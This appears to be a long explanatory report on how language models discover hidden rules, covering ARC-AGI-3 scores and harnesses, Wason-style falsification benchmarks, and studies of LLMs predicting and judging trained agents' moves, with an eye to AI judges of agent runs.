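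Some of this improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. The paper suggests that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models had less need to adapt to new ones. The models would still not have seen the hidden puzzles, but a high score would be weaker evidence that they can find an unfamiliar kind of rule.

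ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. The instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and include no hint of what winning involves. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 games and keeps 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

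Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, analysed one public game, LS20, in detail. The player must reach a goal that opens only when a small figure in the corner of the screen, the "key", matches the figure on the goal in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain floor tiles turns the key or changes its colour or shape. A new player has to work out these rules from how the grid changes.

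### Scoring by action counts

A player that tried everything might finish a level by luck, so ARC Prize counts actions. Reasoning and the use of tools are free. If h is the human action count for a level and a is the model's, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

To find h, the foundation has ten members of the public play each game for the first time and takes the median number of actions among those who finish the level. If h is 10, a model that needs 100 actions scores 1 per cent and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. Without the square, the second model would score 50 per cent, which the foundation considered too generous. The cap of 1.15 limits how much a model can raise its average by finding a shortcut through one level.

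Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches the human action count on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions as the human on level 3 and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25 per cent. It could not have scored above 40 per cent however few actions it took, because the first three levels carry only 6 of the 15 points. In official tests the foundation stops a model after five times the human count, so a model scores at least 4 per cent on any level it finishes.

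A score of 100 per cent is higher than the average human score. ARC Prize describes the games as fully solvable by humans because at least two of the ten testers finished each one, but the baseline leaves out the testers who didn't finish. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

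### Scores from March to December 2026

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The table gives later official scores, in per cent, by harness, the software that feeds a model observations and stores its notes. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A provider adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model, so the model keeps its hidden reasoning from turn to turn.

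| Published | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

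The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results page gives one score per model, apparently from whichever harness scored higher, so the 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2 is most likely an adapter score.

Many news reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's earlier coverage, points out that the two scores come from different tests. Under the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in less than two months.

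With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected action counts to still distinguish people from AI even after models could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

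Smaller systems have improved too. Contest entries must run offline and play all 110 hidden games within nine hours on a single graphics processor. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56 per cent, though nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### What went wrong in the 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two of the models that scored below 1 per cent went wrong. The foundation collected 160 recorded runs of the public games, with the models' reasoning, and wrote a correct strategy for each game. Coding agents compared the reasoning with the strategy to find where a run went wrong, and a person checked the findings by hand. LLMs were therefore judging agents' runs, but they had been given a correct strategy for each game. GPT-5.5's reasoning isn't visible in ordinary tests, so the analysis of it uses separate runs in which the researchers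 had it describe its thinking.

The most common failure was what ARC Prize calls "true local effect, false world model". A world model is an account of how an environment works that a player can use to predict what the player's actions will do. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had worked out that one action turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another apply the paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

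The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played LS20 as if it were Breakout and wasted its actions testing Breakout's rules.

Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this mistaken theory to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

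Opus 4.7 settled quickly on one theory and acted on it even when it was false. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, it gave one explanation nearly all the weight too soon. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect that governs the game, then drifted into comparisons with Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi.

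### Why keeping earlier reasoning changed the scores

When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found a simpler cause for much of this confusion in the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. On its next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

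The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the text passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 past grids. In the recordings that Aioanei and colleagues replayed, people took between 43 and 128 actions to finish the third level of LS20. A model that took that many actions would lose the start of the level from its history before finishing, along with whatever it had observed there about the tiles.

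OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised its earlier history ("compaction") instead of deleting old text. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer interpreted the game from scratch on every turn.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden games suggest that memory matters more than the amount of reasoning per move. The model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, and 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast, and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

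ARC Prize defended its standard harness as the fair way to compare developers, The Decoder reported, and it now publishes both scores. It had good reason to be wary of special harnesses, which can contain their designers' own solutions to a kind of game. In early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the model scored zero on another game, BP35, with or without it. A provider adapter has only general memory features, and its gains appeared on games that the public had never seen, so those gains are much better evidence of what the model can do.

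Better memory does not entirely remove the failures in the replays. Aioanei and colleagues ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a harness that keeps every action and grid in a record the model can search. In one run of LS20, the model stepped on a white plus that turns the key, and concluded that it had collected the plus. The key now matched the goal, so the model walked to the goal, which opened. This result was consistent with both the model's explanation and the correct one. Stepping on the plus again, as a person did in one of the human recordings, would have shown which was right, though it would also have undone the match. The model corrected its mistake several turns later.

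### Completing patterns and discovering rules

Some researchers doubt that LLMs discover rules at all. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang Zhang, 2025) describes them as "pattern completion engines" that can state a principle without being able to apply it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals but insisted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The paper attributes this gap to the networks' architecture and to training by next-token prediction, and expects it to persist in larger models of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* is less skeptical, arguing that models that write out their reasoning can solve some new problems, but only in fields that their training covered well and where they can get exact feedback on their answers.

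The replays from May fit Zhang's description well. Opus 4.7 could state what each action in cd82 did but could not use that knowledge. The gap between versions 2 and 3 also supports the sceptics. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on version 2 and 7.8 per cent on version 3, and Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 and 2.6 per cent. A model that can find a rule in examples that someone else has chosen evidently can't always find one by experiment, although the standard harness may account for part of the difference.

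The later scores are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the objection. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on hidden games without any tools and with only its own notes as memory. A player without a usable rule can still progress by trial and error, but that takes many actions, which the scoring formula penalises heavily. ARC Prize found that the model used its notes to record the state of a game and its own plans in a compact notation it had invented. One plan in the game s5i5 read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate harness that let it run code, the model wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added programs to handle fighting and moving guards as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

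Practice on similar games could explain some of the improvement, as it may have for versions 1 and 2. But a well-practised player still has to find out how each new game works and what counts as winning.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. Zhang's analysis covers models that have no tools and do not write out intermediate steps, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. Today's systems write down a hypothesis, act on it and read the result. They may be completing patterns at each step, but the whole process can still discover a rule. ARC Prize also cautions that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so these results don't establish how well models find rules in messier settings.

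### Playing a game and judging a run

A judge reading an agent's run often has to infer from a history of states and actions how the environment works and what the goal is, as a player of ARC-AGI-3 does. But a player can choose its own experiments. If it isn't sure whether a tile turns the key or is something to collect, it can step on the tile again. A judge has only the steps that the agent happened to take, and in the earlier two-button example, those steps didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

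A player also gets confirmation of its guesses, since a level ends when the player has won it. A judge usually has to decide without that signal. Even with it, a judge could wrongly treat success as proof of understanding, because the players in the ka59 and LS20 runs both reached their goals while holding false theories of how the games worked.

Some harnesses include a step closer to judging. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes another action. Its author reports 99.9 per cent on the public games. Other systems write the rules as a program and run it to see whether it predicts what happened. A judge could apply the same check to a finished run. The check can expose false rules, but a rule that passes may still be wrong. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models,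 Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that there is generally no complete test for a proposed model of an unknown environment. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that deals with this by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses.

Models can also misread evidence they already have. Aioanei and colleagues examined eight levels on which one run had been far less efficient than another. In six, the less efficient run had found a useful rule and then misread or miscalculated something already in its output. At five such points, they gave the model either general advice to check its work or a short note stating the fact it had missed. Its next step matched that of a successful run in 54 of 80 replies with the note and 18 of 80 with the advice, which was slightly less often than with no help.

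They also tested whether a diagnosed mistake had caused a run to fail. They restored failed games to a chosen moment and had the model continue ten times with a correction and ten times without. In one experiment with four such moments, 19 of 40 continuations finished the level without a correction. At one point in the game VC33, pointing out a colour that the model had overlooked raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20 over two rounds. In three other games, the same kind of hint made no difference, and the model finished 14 of 30 continuations with or without it. A judge that found the overlooked colour in those three runs would have been right that the model missed it, but could easily have been wrong to blame it for the failure.

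## Inferring hidden rules from examples and tests

Experiments help a player only if some of them could show its theory is wrong. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a game to find out whether people choose such experiments. He told players that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They then proposed their own triples, learned only whether each one fit, and announced the rule once they felt sure.

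Suppose a player's theory is "even numbers that go up by two". She tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 100, 102, 104, and gets a yes each time. The theory now looks well supported, but Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Every triple that fits her theory also fits his rule, so she could keep testing such triples forever without getting a no. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, both rules give each yes a probability of 1, so the odds between them never change.

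To discover her mistake, she has to try a triple that her theory forbids. If she tries 1, 2, 3 and gets a yes, the theory is wrong. Some forbidden triples won't reveal the mistake, though, such as 6, 4, 2, which gets a no under both her theory and the actual rule.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 players announced the right rule at the first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Players who were right first time had made 1.79 tests that broke their own theory for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for players whose first announcement was wrong.

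Testing cases that should fit a theory can reveal that it is wrong when the theory is too broad, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the hidden rule were "even numbers that go up by two" and the player believed it was "increasing numbers", she would expect 1, 2, 3 to fit, and the answer "no" would refute her theory. But a player doesn't know in advance whether her theory is too broad or too narrow.

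### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because LLMs have very likely read about the original game in training. The hidden rule in each of its 100 games is a broad category: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. The player sees three examples from a narrower category inside it. If the rule is "animal", the examples might be pocketed bat, skimmer and tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates. So the player's first theory is likely to be too narrow, as in Wason's game. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either guesses the rule, or states its current theory and proposes three new items. The same model, in a separate conversation, judges whether all three items fit the rule.

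Of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule most often, in 75 per cent of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 41 per cent. The two lowest scores came from small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B with 21 per cent and GPT-5-Nano with 12 per cent.

In 66 to 82 per cent of their tests, ordinary models proposed items that should fit their theory, while GPT-5.2-Chat did so in 27 per cent. Across the 12 models, those that ran more of these confirming tests won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). The pattern also held within GPT-5.2-Chat's own games, where confirming tests made up 20 per cent of its tests in the games it won and 50 per cent in those it lost. Wrong answers from the model in the answering role don't seem to explain the losses, because the relationship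 hardly changed when the researchers allowed for these errors.

Disconfirming tests did not always lead to the right rule. In one lost game the rule was "artifact", meaning a man-made object, and the examples were relay, primary coil and solenoid. GPT-5.2-Chat learned that gears, springs and pulleys fitted the rule, as did desks, sofas and lamps, while "rock, tree, river" and "cat, dog, bird" did not. It first guessed "man-made components of engineered systems". It then guessed that the words all contained the letter o, citing "chair, car, computer", although "chair" and "car" do not. Later it guessed "non-living things", but it never tried "man-made objects". Theories about spelling, sound or word length appeared in 92 per cent of the games it lost.

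A correlation like this doesn't show whether confirming tests cause failure or whether models resort to them when they are already failing to find the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues have better evidence because they changed how models tested. They used Wason's number game with a variety of rules and up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Without instructions on how to test, all the models ran more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. In one condition, the researchers told the model to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. With this instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B went from 14 disconfirming tests per 100 confirming ones to 54, and its success rate rose from 41 to 61 per cent. Averaged over six reasoning models and two such instructions, success rose from 42 to 56 per cent. Results were mixed for models that answered without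 reasoning.

A model can also learn the habit through training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced under the instruction, then took the instruction away. The trained model did better at the number game and at a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. It also got better at correcting its own mathematics. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it solved 60 per cent within five retries, compared with 33 per cent before training. A 32-billion-parameter model, which had less room to improve, showed no significant gain in mathematics.

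A player also has to judge when it has tested enough. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, examined this with Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule by seeing which cards it allows. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97 per cent of rounds, but after finding the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 turns to announce it. Most of the other models announced rules too early. When they reported 80 per cent confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20 per cent of the time.

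Some of the models' wrong rules were too elaborate. In one round, the rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes and then two nines. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the pairs but added that spades and diamonds must alternate and that no rank could return. The suits had alternated only by coincidence, and the game had already accepted a third nine, which contradicted the second condition. Hugging Face had no human scores for comparison and did not measure whether the models favoured tests that would confirm their guesses.

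### Normal and special rules

In all these games, the player chooses its own tests. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models only a record of play and asked them to state the rules behind it. This is closer to what a judge of agents has to do.

The researchers used versions of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack. Each mixed normal rules, which resemble the familiar ones, with special rules the researchers had invented. In the dice game, for example, a roll whose total was a prime number beat every other roll, including triples. One chess piece moved any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The researchers made 225 chess records by varying the board size and shuffling the rules among the pieces. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the true one three times, and the researchers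 used the majority verdict.

Four of the eight models were ordinary LLMs (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four were reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini). Most scored above 90 per cent on the normal rules. On the special rules, the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones in all four games. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55 and 65 per cent, while the reasoning models scored below 25 per cent.

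The two groups differed in size as well as reasoning, so the result is less clear than it looks. The DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ versions in the test had 32 billion parameters, and Grok-3-Mini was a small model, while the ordinary LLMs were their developers' large models. Size could explain part of the gap, but not the weak results of o3.

### How errors enter a chain of reasoning

Jin and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of reasoning. At each step, the LLM poses a sub-question, answers it and moves its belief part of the way towards what the answer suggests. If e is the error in its belief, then after step k

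eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far a step moves the belief; α is the relevance of the sub-question, from −1 (misleading) to 1 (perfectly relevant); and ε is random error in the answer.

Suppose the error starts at 10, γ is 0.5 and the answers contain no random error. With relevant questions, the error falls to 5 and then 2.5. With irrelevant questions (α = 0), it stays at 10, and with misleading ones (α = −1), it grows to 15 and then 22.5. If the answers do contain random error, each step adds a new error, even when the questions are relevant.

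The paper also derives an ideal length for a chain of reasoning. A short chain leaves the belief far from the answer and a long one accumulates random error, so the expected error should fall and then rise. But if γ, α and the typical size of ε stay the same, the expected squared error either settles towards a fixed level or keeps growing, so the equation alone doesn't produce this U-shape. The error can fall and then rise only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. That is plausible when a model builds on a mistaken conclusion, but the equation doesn't explain why.

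The researchers classified failed chains by hand. Wrong answers to sub-questions accounted for over 80 per cent of failures in most games, and stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8 per cent in every game. The most common of the wrong answers, at 40 to 61 per cent of all failures, came from what they call "math overuse", where a model did arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. In other cases the model generalised from too few examples or invented a rule with no support in the record.

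Guidance fixed much of the problem. The researchers gave the reasoning models a three-stage template: list the relevant objects, propose rules, and check the rules against new cases. They also limited each answer to 1,000 tokens and added worked examples that avoided arithmetic. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 per cent, and the reasoning models then beat the ordinary ones in most games. Their earlier poor results apparently came from how they reasoned rather than from reasoning itself.

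### Whether the effect persists

Jhaveri and colleagues made a fairer comparison by turning reasoning on and off in each of three Qwen3 models on the number game.

| Model | Success without reasoning (%) | Success with reasoning (%) | Disconfirming tests per 100 confirming, without reasoning | Disconfirming tests per 100 confirming, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21 | 35 | 15 |
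| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 34 | 72 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 41 | 50 | 14 |

Reasoning helped all three, even though it made them less inclined to try to disprove their own theories, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better use of the answers. The table also complicates the FalsifyBench finding that reasoning models ran fewer confirming tests than ordinary ones. FalsifyBench compared different models, so the difference may come from their training rather than from the reasoning they did during the game.

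More recent results suggest that reasoning usually helps, with exceptions. Reasoning models got the top scores on FalsifyBench, but two of them, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, scored below every non-reasoning model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning can still lower scores on simple tasks that involve manipulating the characters in a text. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 per cent without reasoning and 81.9 per cent with it. Reasoning made essentially no difference for Gemma4-31B on four of the tasks, where the model was already close to perfect. The 2025 result therefore does not seem to hold for reasoning in general, but none of these studies repeated the four games, so it is unknown how today's largest models would do on the special rules.

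### Comparisons with people

People also find these tasks hard, and LLMs do about as well as people on some of them. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reused an experiment in which people learned made-up words such as "wudsy" from examples. Learners saw small groups of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, decided which were wudsy, and then saw the right answers before the next group. Of the 112 rules, 34 combined features of a single object, such as "blue or small", and the other 78 also depended on the rest of the group, as in "the only blue object".

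The researchers compared accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when most of the learning had already happened. On the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4 scored 99 per cent and people scored 93 per cent. On the other 78 rules, GPT-4 scored 74 per cent, the small open model Gemma-7B scored 78 per cent and people scored 79 per cent.

Gemma-7B could also reproduce people's learning curves, including the dips after a surprising example, but only with training. When trained on human answers, it explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in how people labelled new lists of objects, more than the best earlier model of human learning on this task. A version trained on the correct answers instead was more accurate but explained only 57.6 per cent. The model trained on human answers did as well on 20 rules left out of its training. The training made almost no difference on rules that used a new concept, which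 colour was in the majority or minority.

GPT-4 was worse at finding rules than its labelling accuracy suggested. When the researchers asked it to state its rule before labelling each group, its final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44 per cent of the simpler rules and for none of the other 78. Its labels agreed with its stated rules about 96 per cent of the time, so it was probably using them. Its wrong rules were often close to the true ones. For "the only object in the group that is a blue circle", GPT-4 gave "small blue circle", which produced the right label for 98 per cent of the objects it had seen. Stating a rule also lowered its labelling accuracy, from 99 to 93 per cent on the simpler rules and from 74 to 69 per cent on the others.

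When players choose their own tests, how well they predict the results can be a poor guide to whether they find the rule. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), players built scenes out of coloured blocks and predicted whether each scene fitted a hidden rule. One agent based on Qwen3.8-27B predicted correctly 81 per cent of the time but found the rule in only 16 per cent of games. People predicted correctly 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but found the rule in 73 per cent of the six games they played. Their low accuracy may be a sign of good play, because the scenes that are hardest to predict are the most informative. Agents that relied on a vision-language model to choose scenes learned less from them, by the paper's measure, than they would have from random ones.

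Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, looked at where rule-finding goes wrong. They used 100 tasks that people had already done, in which a rule turns one list of numbers into another. One rule removes duplicates and sorts the rest from largest to smallest. People were right 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o scored 36 per cent when it wrote a program directly from the examples.

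GPT-4o reached 49 per cent with a longer procedure. It first proposed 64 rules in plain language and condensed them to eight. It then wrote programs for each, ran them on the examples and corrected those that failed. The 64 proposals included the true rule in only 46 per cent of trials, and in about a quarter of those trials GPT-4o dropped it when condensing the list. Running the programs caught many errors but seldom turned a wrong rule into a right one.

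The procedure then tried its best program on one new example. An LLM compared the programs that passed with the true rule and judged 45 per cent of them wrong. That LLM could make mistakes, but the figure is high enough to show that one correct prediction is weak evidence that a program is right.

### Judging a run without choosing the tests

A judge of agents reads a finished record, as the models in Jin and colleagues' study did. Suppose an agent's instructions require a manager's approval for any refund above $100, and in one run it issues 30 refunds, all below $100 and all without approval. The record fits both an agent that follows the approval rule and one that ignores it, just as 8, 10, 12 fits both rules in Wason's game. A judge that looks for steps consistent with "the agent follows its instructions" will find 30, but they don't show whether the agent gets approval when the rule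 requires it.

Such a judge should look instead for a step on which the two readings disagree. If the run includes a refund of $140, that step is better evidence about approvals than the other 30 combined. If there is no such refund, the judge should say that the run doesn't show which reading is correct, and a developer who needs to know would have to test the agent on a larger refund.

The models in the four games tended to miss exceptions like the $140 refund. A judge might score well on a test set of ordinary runs and still overlook the one case where the usual procedure doesn't apply, particularly if it starts by assuming that the agent is competent. Given the results from Eleusis, high confidence from the judge would not be much reassurance.

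Some of the remedies could also work for judges, although these studies tested them only on players and rule-finders. A developer could ask the judge to describe what the run would contain if its first reading were wrong, then search for it. The developer could also give the judge written criteria. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, each beaten by at least one person on the first attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 when it had to work out the rules and 69 when given them. A judge given the $100 limit doesn't have to infer it, but it still has to detect the $140 refund.

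## Predicting and judging the moves of a trained agent

In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs part of a trained agent's run and asked them to predict the agent's next move and, separately, to judge whether a proposed move was right. This was an early and direct test of the transfer hypothesis, because the same models read the same kind of record for both tasks.

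### Seven tasks and five questions

The agents had learned seven tasks by trial and error, guided by rewards. Four are standard control exercises: driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), swinging up the end of a two-part hanging arm (Acrobot), swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In the other three, a robot arm pushes a block, hits a puck across a slippery table, or picks up a block and moves it. The runs supplied about 2,000 queries. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and all had to write out their reasoning before answering.

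In MountainCar, the state is two numbers, the car's position x and its velocity v. The agent can accelerate left (action 0), do nothing (1) or accelerate right (2). If a is the action, the next velocity is

v′ = v + 0.001(a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

The engine changes the velocity by at most 0.001 per step. At position 0, on the way up the right-hand hill, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step, so the car can't drive straight up from a standstill. It has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain momentum. The agent loses a point on every step until the car reaches position 0.5.

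Each prompt described the task, including these equations, and listed the most recent states, actions and rewards. The model then answered one of five questions:

- What will the agent do in this state?
- Which action took the agent from this state to the next?
- Is this proposed action right?
- After this action, will each number in the state go up, go down or stay the same?
- How did each number change to produce this state, given the action?

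### How well the models predicted

Lu and colleagues report that LLMs predicted the next action in MountainCar with over 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among three actions. The table shows the range of average scores, in per cent, for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models when the prompt numbered the steps.

| Question | MountainCar | Acrobot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
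| Next action | 69–87 | 45–65 | 4–17 |
| Previous action | 74–80 | 42–55 | 2–21 |
| Next state | 34–41 | 0–0.4 | 5–8 |
| Previous state | 22–35 | 1–3 | 5–8 |

Acrobot also has three actions, but the models beat chance there by a smaller margin. In Pendulum the action is a continuous force, which the researchers divided into ten ranges, and some models scored below the 10 per cent expected by chance. Llama3-8B got at most 11 per cent right when asked to name the range, but up to 48 per cent when asked for the force as a number, which the researchers then sorted into a range. On the robot-arm tasks, where a state has 25 numbers and an action has four, the models did poorly at predicting actions and scored zero at predicting whole states.

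The low scores on states are partly due to strict marking, since all six numbers in an Acrobot state have to be right. But the models also missed answers they could have calculated. In one MountainCar record, the car is at position −0.40838 and its velocity goes from 0.0017447 to −0.0001023, a change of −0.001847. Gravity accounts for −0.000847 of this, which leaves exactly −0.001 for the engine, so the agent accelerated left. The same arithmetic identifies the previous action at any ordinary step, yet the three models averaged between 74 and 80 per cent on identifying it.

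Judging an agent's move often requires predicting the state that would have followed if the agent had acted differently. Current models still have difficulty with this when several parties act at once. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested LLMs on the board game Diplomacy, in which all players' orders take effect together, by replacing one agent's orders and asking for the next board. In most cases where the new orders made no difference, the GPT-6 models still predicted a change, even when the prompt included the other players' orders. A judge that made this mistake would blame or credit an agent for events that would have happened anyway.

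### Longer histories and the simplest guess

In Lu and colleagues' tests, giving the models a few steps of history generally improved their predictions. Adding more history then stopped helping or made the predictions worse, most clearly for Llama3-70B. On MountainCar, the best history length was between one and five steps, depending on the model. GPT-4o did best with one step on three tasks and two steps on the fourth. On Acrobot, Llama3-70B did best with no history.

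A model that does best with no history is probably working out what a sensible agent would do in the current state, since it can't be learning this agent's habits. In MountainCar, that takes little information, because an agent can rock the car out of the valley mostly by pushing it in the direction it is already moving.

An even simpler method is to guess that the agent will repeat its last action. Suppose that in a 100-step run the agent accelerates right for 15 steps, left for 35 and right for the last 50. It changes action only twice, so the guess is right on 97 of the 99 steps after the first. Lu and colleagues compare the models only with random guessing and do not report a score for repetition. Their agent behaved less regularly than the one in this example, and some of its moves looked illogical to a human reviewer. Even so, repetition would score higher than Llama3-70B's 87 per cent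 unless the agent changed action about once every eight steps or more often.

The models' mistakes make the missing comparison more important. Near the end of a MountainCar run, the agent accelerates right on every step until it reaches the goal. Predicting that the agent will repeat its last action would get all but the first of these steps right. GPT-3.5 kept getting them wrong however much history it had, because it expected the agent to brake to avoid overshooting. Overshooting doesn't matter, because the run ends as soon as the car reaches position 0.5. The 75 per cent figure is better than chance, but it doesn't show that the models understood the agent.

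### Judging a proposed action

To test judgement, the researchers showed each model the last three steps of a MountainCar run and a proposed next action, which was sometimes the agent's real action and sometimes a different one. The model had to argue for or against the proposed action. The researchers marked the verdicts both automatically and manually. Automatic marking always treated the agent's real action as right and any other action as wrong. In manual marking, a human reviewer decided whether the model's verdict was correct, whatever the agent had done.

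| Model | Correct by human review (%) | Correct by the agent's real action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 |
| Llama3-70B | 67 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 67 |
| Llama3-8B | 40 | 52 |

The automatic standard and the reviewer's standard differ when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the car is rolling right with enough speed to reach the goal, but the agent accelerates left. The reviewer would accept a model's objection to this move, while the automatic standard would count it as an error. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B scored slightly higher with the reviewer, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that larger models judge moves by what an ideal agent would do.

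The evidence for this is thin. The table covers only 50 steps of one task, so GPT-4o's four-point difference comes from about two verdicts, and the margin of error on its 85 per cent is about ten points either way. The difference between the two standards was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). The researchers infer from this that the agent was close to optimal, but the test compared only four pairs of scores, so only a large and consistent difference could have been significant. They also don't report what share of the proposed actions were real, so we can't tell what a judge that always agreed would have scored.

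The prompt may also have encouraged the models to expect good play, because it described the agent as "optimally trained for solving the given task". The judging question, however, invited the model to look for flaws in the action. A fairer test of whether models assume competence would describe the same run as a trained agent's in one prompt and a beginner's in another.

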